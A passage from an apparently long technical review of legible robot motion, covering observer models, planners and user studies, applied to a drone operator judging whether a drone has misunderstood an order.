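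The legibility setting is relative to the set of curves being ranked. A setting of 1 means the most legible curves in that set, and 0 means the middle of the ranking, which may not be the movement people expect. The observer model is also simpler than Dragan's, since it uses only the robot's distance to each goal and ignores where the robot started. If one crossing were nearer to the launch site, the model would rate it the more likely goal before the drone had moved.

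In simulated reaching tasks with two blocks, raising the setting made the movements steadily more legible according to the formula, and at the highest setting they roughly matched those of *Legibility Diffuser*. No human observers took part, but Shi and colleagues say they plan to test with people next.

*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) automates the decision of when to exaggerate a motion. The software draws an ellipse that contains the robot and its target. If another goal falls inside the ellipse, the scene is classed as ambiguous and the robot moves legibly. Otherwise, it takes an efficient path. The drone would therefore bend its path if the crossings were two kilometres apart and fly straight if they were twenty kilometres apart.

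The method needs the position of every goal and a set of example movements. The tests used 200 examples per task, which a program generated as random curves. The main model learns from all of them. Two small add-on networks then learn, one from the most legible fifth and the other from the most efficient fifth, so the robot is unlikely to be more legible than the best examples. Computing a movement took about five seconds on a workstation graphics card, nearly all of it for the main model. That delay would be tolerable before a drone launches but awkward if it had to replan in the air.

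Jacquet Crétides and colleagues compared three motion generators on a score that favours distance from the wrong goal when the goals are close together and short paths when the goals are far apart. In ambiguous arm-reaching scenes, their method scored 0.58, slightly behind their own reconstruction of *Legibility Diffuser* (0.61) and ahead of a plain diffusion model (0.52). In unambiguous scenes it scored 0.74, against 0.43 and 0.61 respectively. This lead is less impressive than it looks, because the score rewards the same switch that they built into their method. They also ran the method on a real arm, but left the study of how people would read its movements to future work.

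### Legibility in a sequence of actions

A machine often reveals its goal through what it does before it sets off. If inspecting the ford requires a thermal camera and inspecting the bridge doesn't, a ground crew robot that fits the camera first reveals the goal earlier than one that first charges the battery, which both jobs need.

Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, carry legibility over to plans of this kind. They write their problems in PDDL, a standard language that lists the available actions, what each one requires and what it changes. To judge how well the actions seen so far fit a goal, they compare two plans:

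R = cost of the cheapest plan for the goal ÷ cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions

Suppose both inspections normally take ten steps, and an operator sees the robot attach the thermal camera. The ford plan still takes ten steps, so R is 1. The bridge plan now takes twelve because the robot has to remove the camera, so R is 0.83. The probability of each goal grows exponentially with R divided by a constant that someone has to choose. With a constant of 0.1, the ford is about five times as likely as the bridge. Because this model divides costs, whereas Dragan's subtracts them, two wasted steps count for less here in a longer plan.

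To find a legible plan, Persiani and Hellström use an existing planner to generate up to 200 different plans that all reach the true goal. They score each by how clearly it indicates that goal, averaged over its steps, subtract a penalty for length, and keep the best. The method works with any problem written in PDDL and needs no special planner, but it takes a lot of computation. Scoring 200 plans of 15 steps against four candidate goals requires solving roughly 12,000 small planning problems. Persiani and Hellström don't report running times.

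They tested the method on nine standard sets of planning problems, with no human observers. The table shows results for four of the nine, for an observer who sees every action. A legibility gain of 2 means that the chosen plan's legibility score was twice that of the lowest-cost plan.

| Problem set | Legibility gain, no length penalty | Plan length compared with cheapest | Legibility gain, small penalty | Plan length compared with cheapest |
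|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Kitchen tasks | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Moving on a grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

In some problems the planner could raise the score indefinitely by repeating loops of actions. Dragan and Srinivasa found the same kind of drift in paths, and the length penalty limits it here as the trust region did there. With a penalty ten times larger, the plans were almost identical to the most efficient ones and the gain disappeared. In grid navigation, the problem closest to a drone choosing a route, extra steps barely raised the score at any penalty.

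Persiani and Hellström build on earlier research into transparent planning, in which an agent tracks what an observer probably believes about its goal and picks actions that correct those beliefs. In that research, the agent and the observer shared one description of the task. Persiani and Hellström let their descriptions differ, so a plan has to be legible under the observer's description. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) deals with a related case, where the observer sees only part of what the agent does but the agent knows which part.

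One example is a scout robot searching a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows it on a map outside. The map shows the rooms but not the obstacles, which only the robot's sensors can detect. The robot estimates what the commander's map looks like and picks a route that would make sense on that map for only one room, even though this takes it over some rough ground. The commander doesn't have to mark anything on the map, but the route's legibility depends on the accuracy of the robot's estimate. The robot also announces its goal aloud before it sets off, and the legible route keeps confirming that goal along the way.

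## Do people recognise the goal sooner, and does that help them work with the robot?

Researchers have scored several of the planners described so far only with formulas, often closely related to the ones the planners optimise. These scores don't show whether people read the movements as the formulas predict. The group that proposed the formulas ran the first sizeable test of this, and most claims about legible motion still start from that test.

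### Three characters, two reaches

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online for a study that used videos of a reach for the right-hand one of two objects placed close together. A simulated dot, the robot HERB and a human each performed the reach in two videos. According to the formulas, one reach was more predictable and the other more legible.

The path was meant to be the only difference between the two videos, so HERB kept the same timing, elbow position and finger movements in both. The researchers cropped the person's head out of the frame, since a glance would have revealed the goal, and slowed all the videos down.

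One part of the experiment measured predictability. Participants knew the goal, looked at the character before it moved, and drew the path they expected. They then watched both videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched that path. In the other part, participants didn't know the goal. Each watched a single video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew it. The scoring was the same as in the trust-region experiment and favoured early correct answers.

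The legible reaches averaged 6.75 on this score and the predictable ones 5.73, while stopping at random and guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference was significant (p = 0.019) but small. The effect size (eta squared) was 0.02, so the type of reach accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's scores. By a rough estimate, someone who watched the legible reach would have outscored someone who watched the predictable one a little under 60% of the time. As expected, people also rated the predictable reach as more predictable, by 0.8 points, with the same effect size of 0.02.

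The formula predicted only a small difference for HERB, but the advantage of the legible reach looked strong for both HERB and the dot. It looked weaker for the human. People who watched the human were usually right but waited longer before answering.

### Five people, five ideas of how HERB reaches

The predictable reach was meant to be the one people expected, and it was for the dot and the human. But for HERB, people rated the legible reach as matching their expectations at least as well. The drawings were consistent with these ratings. Nearly everyone drew a straight line for the dot and the human, but for HERB some drew straight lines and others drew something like the legible path.

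Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five local people without a technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it came in from the right. Another also expected the hand to come from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a person. A third thought HERB would move one joint at a time, so its hand would follow two straight lines with a corner between them. The fourth expected a grasp from above, and the fifth thought HERB would push against the other object to get hold of the target.

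The researchers had assumed a cost function that favours straight lines. It suited a dot but not HERB, whose arm has an elbow, and no other single function would have suited all five people. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have to adapt to each observer.

The legible reach was more robust to the wrong cost function, probably because a hand moving away from the red object is hard to explain as a reach for it, whatever the observer believes about HERB's joints. Similarly, operators may disagree about whether a drone should follow the valley or the ridge, but they would probably still agree that a flight to the bridge wouldn't begin by heading east.

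### Making tea with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested how well 18 people worked with a real robot, rather than how early they stopped a video. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant collected the ingredients for that cup from bins of the same colour. The sooner the participant worked out which cup the robot was reaching for, the sooner they could start.

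Each round had four orders. Participants knew that the robot would take the two front cups before the two back cups, so they had to work out the goal only on the first and third orders. The cups were far apart on the first order. On the third, which was the main test, they were closer together and further from the robot. Everyone did a practice round with predictable motion, then one round each with functional, predictable and legible motion, in a sequence that varied between participants.

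The main measure was coordination time, which ran from the robot's first movement until the participant named the right colour or reached for the right ingredients. On the third order, it was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. On the first order, it did not differ, as the theory predicts for goals that are far apart.

Functional motion was much worse than either legible or predictable motion. However, the researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and used the least legible one, because they wanted to see what happens when a planner that ignores the observer produces a misleading path by accident. The result therefore shows how bad functional motion can get, but it is weak evidence of how bad it usually is.

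The gain shrank by the end of the task. Total time, measured until the last ingredient touched the tray, was not significantly shorter with legible than with predictable motion (p = 0.27). In the videos, some people identified the cup early and started on the ingredients, but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check, which may explain the smaller gain. Even so, 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion. A split at least that uneven would occur less than one time in a hundred if the type of motion made no difference, so legible motion probably saved a little time that the comparison of averages did not detect.

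An operator may guess early that the drone is heading for the ford but still want a second look before redirecting it. Legible motion may therefore speed up the operator's guess by more than it speeds up their response.

Twelve of the 18 participants preferred legible motion overall, and it did significantly better than predictable motion on a combined score for which program felt fastest, felt easiest and was their favourite. On the longer questionnaires about trust, comfort and fluency, legible motion tended to score higher than predictable motion, but not significantly. Both scored higher than functional motion on every scale.

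People also read intentions into the functional motion. Its odd twists came from a planner that searches by random sampling, but participants thought that the robot was looking around before choosing, playing with them, or had tricked them. One person preferred it to the other motions, and a couple of people rated it the most intelligent. A drone operator may likewise assume there is a reason for an odd route.

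### Whatever is easy to read feels natural

Dragan and colleagues expected participants to rate the legible motion as easier to read and the predictable motion as closer to what they would have expected. Instead the two ratings were strongly correlated (0.91), and people tended to rate the legible motion higher on both. Some called it "direct" or "efficient", although its path was longer. Some remembered the predictable motion as starting towards the wrong cup, though it hadn't.

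The researchers call this rationalisation. When people need to read the robot's goal to do the task, they seem to decide afterwards that they would have expected the motion that made the goal easy to read. To check, the researchers ran an online follow-up with 16 people who had no cups to match. These people thought about how the robot would move, watched both motions, and chose the one that better matched their expectation. They chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time.

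The follow-up is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.0251 suggests. That value matches 22 choices out of 32, so each person probably chose twice, and two choices by one person aren't independent. A result of 11 people out of 16 could easily be chance. But the result fits the larger video study, where people who knew the goal also found the dot's straight path closer to what they expected.

An operator might see a legible flight as wandering off course. The swing to the side didn't bother the tea makers, but they needed to know the goal. An operator who never thought of the ford has no goal to work out, and is more like the people in the follow-up.

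### When a straight reach does as well

Other groups have found that straight or simple movements convey a goal as well as curved legible ones, or better. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues used a live Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, and a row of 15 cups, ten of them within its reach. Thirty people sat facing the robot and turned a pointer towards the cup they thought it was reaching for. The pointer recorded their guesses throughout each eight-second reach, and the researchers noted when it settled on the right cup.

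They compared five kinds of reach:

| Reach | Path of the hand | Direction of the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, pointing | Straight line | Towards the cup |
| Curved, pointing | Exaggerated curve | Towards the cup |
| Overhead | Moves above the cup, then down | Down |
| Straight, hand down | Straight line | Down |
| Shortest for the joints | Whatever moves the joints least | Varies |

People generally recognised the goal soonest with the straight pointing reach, followed by the curved one. The reach that moved the joints least was the slowest to read, especially early on, and it often overshot the cup and came back. The curve didn't help, but it didn't clearly hurt either. Zhao and colleagues list every pair of reaches that differed significantly, and the straight and curved pointing reaches are not among those pairs. The results are therefore not proof that curves make motion harder to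 read, although they have sometimes been taken that way.

Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues think the number of cups explains the difference from the earlier experiments. Most cups in a row have neighbours on both sides, like the middle one of three crossings, and for such a goal the observer model also favours the straight path. So this result is evidence against exaggerating the motion everywhere, but not against the model. They also warn that success in the uncluttered scenes used in most legibility research may not carry over to cluttered ones.

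The direction of the hand had a clearer effect than the curve of its path. Two of the reaches followed the same straight line, and people identified the right cup significantly sooner when the hand pointed at it than when the hand pointed down. A planner that changes only the path does not provide this cue. A drone's closest equivalent might be the direction its nose or camera points, if the operator's display shows it.

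The number of objects can't explain the next result. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) first watched 14 people reach for one of two bottles, sometimes while trying to make their choice as clear as possible to an observer. The participants hardly exaggerated their movements, except in some cases where one bottle partly blocked the other. They slowed down, opened their hand earlier, and often changed their grip, for instance taking the further bottle from the top. Two people in a pilot did swing their arms out widely, but both already knew the research on legible motion.

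The team then gave these cues to a simulated robot arm, alone and in every combination, and showed 30 people 96 videos with two objects on a table. The score was the fraction of the video that had passed when the person guessed correctly, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower scores were better.

| Cues in the robot's reach | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.629 |
| Changed grip | 0.515 |
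| Exaggerated path and changed grip | 0.493 |
| Changed grip and longer reach | 0.460 |
| All four cues | 0.444 |

Exaggeration alone made people's guesses significantly worse, and it helped only together with a changed grip. Kebüde and colleagues suspect the viewpoint. Participants watched on a flat screen from across the table, where depth is hard to judge, and the arm only ever swung sideways. The exaggeration also came from the movements of one participant in the first experiment, and no observer model had shaped it. (The benefit of a longer reach is partly an effect of the scoring, since a guess after one second counts as earlier in a three-second video than in a two-second one.)

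In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (2016), Bodden, Rakita and colleagues ran a series of experiments comparing several ways of generating arm movements. They found that which worked best depended on the design of the arm and on how success was measured. Kebüde and colleagues read the paper as showing that simple, straight motions can be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how human the robot looks.

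The drone on a map is closer to the case where legible motion worked well. The operator sees it from directly above as a dot, so a bend to the east is fully visible and there is no arm to make the motion harder to interpret. With two crossings, the drone has a clear direction to bend in. If the map showed a dozen crossings along the river, the Baxter result would be the better guide, and the drone might as well fly straight.

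### Getting used to the robot

People might not need legible motion if they could learn how a particular robot moves. Each participant in the Baxter experiment watched the same 50 recorded reaches three times, in a new order each time, and got faster. Most of the improvement came between the first and second rounds. By the third round they were well practised and may have been getting tired.

The overhead reach and the straight reach with the hand down improved least with practice. The reach that moved the joints least improved the most, but it never caught up with the straight pointing reach, which agrees with the preliminary finding by Dragan and Srinivasa that familiarity helps less when a movement is unnatural to begin with. Zhao and colleagues point out that participants saw identical recordings from the same starting position every time. A robot that plans afresh for each task would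 give people less to memorise.

One of the tea makers noticed that the cups came in the same order every round. By his third round, which used functional motion, he hardly needed to watch the robot. Knowing what the robot is likely to do next can help more than any improvement in how it moves.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how people respond to legible motion after weeks of working with it. Dragan and colleagues ask whether it would eventually become predictable, and it plausibly could. An operator who has seen a drone bend away from the rejected crossing fifty times could come to read the bend as a signal, as drivers read an indicator, and stop wondering whether something is wrong. The drone would have to bend the same way each time for that to work.

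### Robots at work

Warehouse workers do have that kind of long experience. Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going?!* collects findings about motion from five small studies of Amazon robots that move carts among people. The largest was a focus group of 24 workers, half of whom had worked near such a robot. The workers wanted a robot that passes them to move predictably, for example by continuing in a straight line. They also wanted it to give a simple signal, such as blinkers, when people are near and its intention is unclear.

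This is a preference for predictable motion plus an explicit signal. The studies didn't test legible motion against it because the researchers couldn't change how the robots moved, so the workers may never have seen how a well-planned bend could show a robot's goal. The workers also share narrow aisles with the robots, where a swing to one side gets in somebody's way, which is less often a problem for drones.

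The workers still read a lot into movement. In one study, 16 people walked behind and towards a robot that used lights as turn signals. Apart from the lights, which the researchers kept asking about, participants commented most on motion, twice as often as on safety, the next most common topic. Some of their inferences were shaky. When the robot stopped abruptly for no visible reason, one participant inferred that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person, without knowing whether it could detect one.

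One of the researchers also spent a shift moving carts. Workers there are trained to use their voices and hand signals at junctions, but they rarely do. They look at the load instead, because an empty pallet jack is usually going to the centre of the building and a full one to the loading docks. In the observer model, the load sets the prior, so often no special movement is needed.

The laboratory results come from people who were paying attention. The video studies told viewers to guess the goal, and the tea makers couldn't begin their part until they knew it. Zhao and colleagues redesigned their equipment so that answering took as little thought as possible. An earlier version demanded more attention and showed a bigger gap between the best and worst reaches, so they suggest that legibility could matter more to a distracted person. This is a guess, because the early trials also varied the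 length of the reaches. Recent research on robots in hallways studies distraction directly.

Videos are still common, because they are cheap and every viewer sees the same thing. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) also uses short videos, asking viewers to predict a four-legged robot's next action. It compares expressive movement with lights, text and sound, which is closer to the choice a drone's designer faces.

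In the experiments with two objects or a row of cups, the viewers had not told the robot what to fetch, so there was no order for it to misunderstand. A fast correct guess shows that they could read the movement, but the experiments did not test whether a person who expects a drone to go to the bridge would notice it setting off for the ford.

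## Can movement show how a machine has understood a command?

A robot can misunderstand a person only if the person wants something from it, which is always the case in shared autonomy. For example, when someone who has trouble using their arms steers a robot arm with a joystick, they choose the goal and the robot can only guess what it is.

### Showing a guess

In Dragan's work, the robot has a goal, and its legible motion reveals that goal to an observer who doesn't know it. In shared autonomy, the person already knows the goal and needs to see the robot's guess. *Legible Shared Autonomy* adapts legible motion to this purpose. In its main example, a person steers an arm towards a tissue near a cup. Once ordinary software assigns a fairly high probability to the tissue, it helps by moving the arm straight there, which looks much like moving it straight to the cup. As a result, the person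 keeps steering after a correct guess, when they could let go, and notices a wrong guess only when the arm is well off course.

A drone operator may keep watching a drone that has understood the command, or may notice too late that it has misunderstood and is heading for the ford.

Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, distinguish a robot's intent from its inference. The intent is the goal the robot is pursuing now. The inference also includes the other goals it rates as likely and its confidence. A drone flying east toward a ford shows its intent, but it would fly the same way whether its software gave the ford a probability of 0.95 or 0.55.

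### How the arm chooses its movements

The software in *Legible Shared Autonomy* keeps a probability for each candidate goal, and updates it by Bayes' rule each time the person moves the joystick:

new P(goal) ∝ P(joystick movement | goal) × old P(goal)

Inferring a person's goal from their movements relies on the assumption that people mostly choose movements that bring the arm closer to their goal without much effort. Suppose a push to the left is twice as likely from someone who wants the tissue as from someone who wants the cup. If the two goals start out equally likely, one such push raises the probability that the person wants the tissue from 0.5 to 0.67, and a second raises it to 0.8. A drone gets no further evidence of this kind after a verbal order, so if it guesses wrong at launch, it stays wrong until the operator steps in.

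The robot then has to choose its own movement. Dragan's score needs the whole path, but here the person may push the joystick at any moment, so nobody knows the rest of the path. The software therefore scores one small step at a time:

legibility = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | closest rival)

The closest rival is the other goal that would best explain the movement. Both probabilities come from the same model of how people steer, so the score measures how clearly the movement would reveal the goal if the person had made it. A score near zero means the movement fits both goals about equally well, and a negative score means it fits the rival better.

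The drone example shows why the software can't use this score alone. If the drone flies its first hundred metres straight towards the ford, its distance to the ford shrinks by two metres more than its distance to the bridge. If it flies them due east, the difference is twenty metres, but the drone gets only about ten metres closer to the ford. The software therefore adds a term for progress towards the goal, multiplies legibility by a weight, and considers only directions within a cone around the straight line to the goal.

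What the arm actually does is a blend of the person's command and the robot's chosen movement. The person's share is:

share = 0.6 − 0.4 × confidence × nearness

Confidence is 0 until the inferred goal has a probability above 0.6, and then rises to 1 at certainty. Nearness rises from 0 when the goal is far away to 1 when it is close. The person therefore has 60% of the control at first and as little as 20% at the end. If they let go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely. Letting go is meant to show that the person is satisfied, but a distracted person might let go too.

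### Two studies

In the first study, 20 people used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two targets on a screen. The targets were about two degrees apart as seen from the start, compared with eleven degrees for the drone's crossings. Halfway through each of 15 trials, the system paused and asked the participant whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred. Everyone worked with ordinary assistance and with two levels of legibility.

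| | Ordinary assistance | Medium legibility | High legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt that the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the inferred target correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Average rating for intuitiveness (1 to 10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Average rating for collaboration (1 to 10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With ordinary assistance, people named the target correctly little more than half the time. Medium legibility removed nearly all of the uncertainty. High legibility brought almost no further improvement, and some participants found it too assertive. With either level of legibility, people also pushed the joystick about half as much as they did with ordinary assistance.

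The 96% and 99% are less conclusive than they look, because participants already knew which target they wanted. Somebody who felt understood would naturally name their own target as the robot's, and they would be right whenever the robot had guessed right. The answers to the two questions agree exactly in both legible conditions, as they would if people had answered this way. The study is therefore good evidence that legible motion convinces people that a robot has understood them, but weaker evidence that they could tell when it hadn't.

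In the second study, 15 people steered a real arm towards one of two small boxes, eight centimetres apart. With the legible arm, ratings for intuitiveness rose from 5.08 to 8.25 and ratings for collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17. Control effort, the average strength of the person's joystick input, fell by 27%. Reaching the box took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, and the test statistic implies that no participant had a faster average time with the legible arm. Because effort was averaged over a longer trial, total input fell by less, roughly 18%. Only the screen study measured whether people could name the robot's guess, because pausing the real arm midway to ask them could have been unsafe.

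Both studies used two targets, so *Legible Shared Autonomy* doesn't show what would happen with many objects, or with one target behind another on the same line of approach. It also didn't test cases where the robot was confident and wrong. It warns that legible motion could then make the mistake more noticeable but also harder to resist, because a confident robot takes more control.

The robot's share of control also grows as the arm nears the goal. By the formula, even a robot certain of the target would have had only a little over half of the control at the start of the screen task, about 70% halfway and 80% near the end. The paper's justification is that goals most need telling apart during the final approach. The opposite would be better for someone who must catch a mistake before a commit point, since the person's own steering dilutes the robot's signal most early on. A drone that flies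 itself has no joystick input to dilute its movement, so it could move legibly from the start.

### Reading each other's movements

In *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues built a robot that read a person's movements and signalled its intent through its own. A person reached for a cup on the left or right of a table, and the robot took one from the other side. The robot then chose one of two bins to empty its cup into, and the person had to use the same bin. In some rounds, the robot tracked a blue glove on the person's hand and predicted which side they would choose before they grasped the cup. In others, it waited until a cup was gone. It moved towards the bin either legibly or predictably.

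Taking the cup on the other side was a kind of implicit confirmation, because the robot's first reach showed which side it thought the person had chosen. Only the movement to the bin was legible in Dragan's sense, and it showed the robot's own choice.

The measurements on 18 students were mixed. The type of motion had at most a weak effect on how soon people started towards a bin (p just under 0.09) and no significant effect on how soon they committed to one. People's movements overlapped most with the robot's when it had exactly one of the two abilities. Speed is a poor measure here because many participants weren't trying to be quick and timed their pouring to match the robot's.

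Legible motion had a clearer effect on the ratings, raising the scores for fluency, the robot's contribution and its capability. Of the 14 people who thought one version was significantly better than the rest, seven chose the one with both legible motion and intent recognition, four chose legible motion alone, two chose intent recognition alone and one chose the version with neither.

Chang and colleagues excluded rounds in which intent recognition failed, which they defined as the person having to reach more than twice. That is reasonable for a study of teamwork, but those rounds would matter most to an operator whose drone had misunderstood a command.

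### Why an operator isn't a neutral observer

People who watch a video of a robot reaching for one of two objects have no reason to expect either one. An operator who has given an order does, so their prior favours the bridge. The effect of that prior is easiest to follow as odds:

odds of the ford now = odds of the ford before launch × how many times better the ford explains the flight than the bridge does

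An operator who is 95% sure before launch that the drone has understood gives the ford odds of 1 to 19. By the halfway point, those odds have grown by a factor of 2.65 on the straight path and 16.9 on the bent one, which gives the probabilities of 0.12 and 0.47 mentioned earlier. The table shows how strongly these probabilities depend on the operator's initial confidence.

| Operator's confidence, before launch, that the drone understood | Suspicion of the ford halfway, straight path | Suspicion of the ford halfway, bent path |
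|---|---|---|
| 50% (a neutral observer) | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The same calculation gives the point at which the operator starts to think the ford more likely than the bridge. If the operator is initially 95% confident in the bridge, this happens on the straight path about 16 seconds before the commit point, which is two kilometres short of the ford. On the bent path it happens about two and a quarter minutes before the commit point. The bend helps the operator nearly as much as it helps a neutral observer, but the operator needs it more because they start out strongly expecting the bridge.

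If the drone really does understand 19 orders out of 20, the operator is right to put the probability that it is heading for the ford at only 0.12 halfway along the straight path. Even that is reason enough to look again if looking takes little effort and a wasted flight would be a serious loss.

The low figure becomes a mistake when the operator is too confident that the drone has understood, and people who give instructions tend to be overconfident. *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002) reports an experiment in which people said ambiguous sentences while trying to convey one particular meaning. Speakers overestimated how often listeners understood them. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning didn't systematically make that error, so knowing the meaning wasn't enough to cause the overconfidence.

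Those listeners were people, and nobody knows whether operators overestimate a drone's understanding by as much. Suppose a drone correctly interprets 80% of ambiguous orders and its operator assumes 95%. Halfway along the straight path, the operator would put the chance of a misunderstanding at 0.12 when it should be 0.40. The finding about overhearers suggests an easy remedy for crews of two, which is to have the flight watched by the colleague who heard the order but didn't give it, since that person may be the better judge.

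All of this keeps the efficiency setting at 5 per kilometre and assumes that operators weigh evidence according to Bayes' rule. No experiment has tested that assumption on people who supervise drones.

### When the right flight looks wrong

In this example, the drone understands the command 95% of the time and heads for the bridge. An operator who starts out 95% sure of this is 98% sure once the drone is halfway along the straight path. If the drone bends west to rule out the ford, the operator is 99.7% sure. The detour adds almost no certainty and makes the flight look slightly odd.

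Dragan's formula doesn't measure how odd a path is, because a fault isn't among its candidate goals. Suppose the operator adds one and, after watching half of a straight flight, puts the chance of a fault at 1%. Suppose also that a faulty drone is as likely to fly one path as another. For a working drone going to the bridge, the gentle bend that mirrors the one through (1.5, 5) is 2.65 times less likely than the straight path, so the chance of a fault rises to 2.6%. A wide swing through (−3, 5), which adds a minute to the flight, is about 340 times less likely than the straight path, so the chance rises to 77%. The operator would probably recall the drone, even though it had understood the order and made its destination as clear as it could.

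These numbers depend on the assumption about faulty drones, but they agree with Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that people who saw a very exaggerated path came to believe the dot was heading for neither goal. An operator has another reason to misread the bend. If they think of the ford at all, they think of it as a mistake the drone might make, and may not expect the drone to bend its path to rule it out.

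The drone can't reserve the bend for flights where it has misunderstood the order, because its software can't identify them. It can either bend on every flight or bend only when its software classifies the order as ambiguous, which would spare the operator the bend on orders with one sensible reading. Over twenty flights, the gentle bend adds a little over three minutes of flying, and on the one flight going to the wrong place it gives the operator about two more minutes to notice. The bend is worth the extra time if the operator has learned what it is for, but not if each one leaves them wondering.

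### When people step in

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what people do when a robot is about to make a mistake and they know the right answer. Sixty people each watched a robot arm put 64 coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and could push the arm to a different place at any time. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it did well. In fact, the robot followed fixed paths, and everyone got the full payment.

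One group had a poor robot, which was on course to succeed in 25% of trials, and the other had a good one, which was on course to succeed in 75%. Within each group, the arm's motion was legible, predictable or illegible. In the illegible motion, the arm first headed towards holes it wasn't going to use.

| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Path left at the first correction, legible motion | 4% | 16% |
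| Path left at the first correction, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |
| Failures that people let pass | 11% | 3% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2% | 10% |

People corrected the good robot earlier than the poor one, missed fewer of its failures and interfered more often when it was doing fine. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the good robot and so correct it later. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign that it will fall short, but give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

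A good record should make an operator slower to believe that the drone is going to the wrong place, but in this study it also made people quicker to act on a small doubt. Operators may therefore needlessly recall a trusted drone that curves away from the ford more often than they would an unreliable one.

Legible motion itself made no detectable difference to when people stepped in, or to how well they judged whether a correction was needed. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether legible motion helps people catch a robot's mistakes, and it is discouraging but not decisive. Each combination of robot and motion had only ten people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Half of the planned failures were also near misses, in which the robot put the shape down close to the right hole. An early movement towards the wrong colour can reveal a mistake, but a near miss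 looks like a success until the last moment.

Participants also had no reason to hurry, since a push just before the arm released the shape worked as well as one at the start. Even with the good robot, they let it travel about 85% of its path before stepping in. The drone's commit point comes after 80% of the direct flight to the ford, so operators who waited as long as these participants would act too late, however legible the flight, unless their display marked the commit point.

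Legibility had one effect on how people pushed. When the robot performed poorly, harder pushes went with more precise corrections if its motion was predictable, but this link was significantly weaker if its motion was legible. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest predictable motion for robots that still make many mistakes, if the aim is to learn from the corrections.

The study also bears on whether a machine may treat silence as agreement. Participants had one robot to watch and nothing else to do, yet based on the rates in the table, about a quarter of the trials they let pass with the poor robot were failures, compared with about 1% with the good one. (Wang and colleagues report this share directly as 4% and 7%, which doesn't fit their other rates.) If the calculated figures are right, silence is a less reliable sign of agreement with the poor robot, which needs correcting more often.

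### What movement can't show

A flight can show which of two ways a machine has understood an order only if the two readings would produce different flights. If both would have produced the same flight so far, the operator can't use it to tell which one the machine has adopted. Legible motion exaggerates differences between flights, but it can't create a difference where both readings call for the same flight.

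| Part of the order | Two ways to take it | Where the flights part |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The bridge, or the ford | From launch |
| Route | Along the valley, or over the ridge | At the first fork |
| Side | Upstream of the bridge, or downstream | On the approach |
| Identity of the target | The lorry on the bridge, or the van beside it | After arrival, if at all |
| Constraint | Stay south of the river, or cross if useful | At the river |
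| Stopping | Turn back at 40% battery, or at 20% | When the battery reaches 40% |

Legible motion suits destination, route and side because all three affect where the drone flies. Researchers have extended Dragan's formula to the choice of side. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) cites work in which a robot shows whether it will pass to the left or the right of somebody walking towards it, and the "goals" are regions that move with the person. A drone could likewise drift upstream early to show which side of the bridge it will inspect, but the two sides are so close together that the operator would learn little from the drift until the drone was near.

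The lorry and the van are both at the bridge, so flying there can't show which one the machine has identified as the target, but a display can name it. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) gave 25 people a joystick-controlled arm that guessed which object they wanted. They compared giving no explicit sign of the guess with four ways of stating it. A screen drew a box around the inferred object, or boxes around all the objects with their names and confidence scores, and a voice gave much the same information in words.

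With all four kinds of feedback, the robot's guess matched the person's goal for more of the time than with no feedback, in both a simple shelving task and a cluttered sorting task. The guess also changed less often, and Belsare and colleagues count these changes as corrections. The four didn't differ significantly on either measure, so adding confidence scores to the inferred goal had no measurable benefit. In the cluttered task, 48% of participants preferred the single box and 16% preferred the full set. Belsare and colleagues argue that motion alone may not reveal a robot's guess, but the arm without feedback didn't move legibly, so the study doesn't show how legible motion would have compared.

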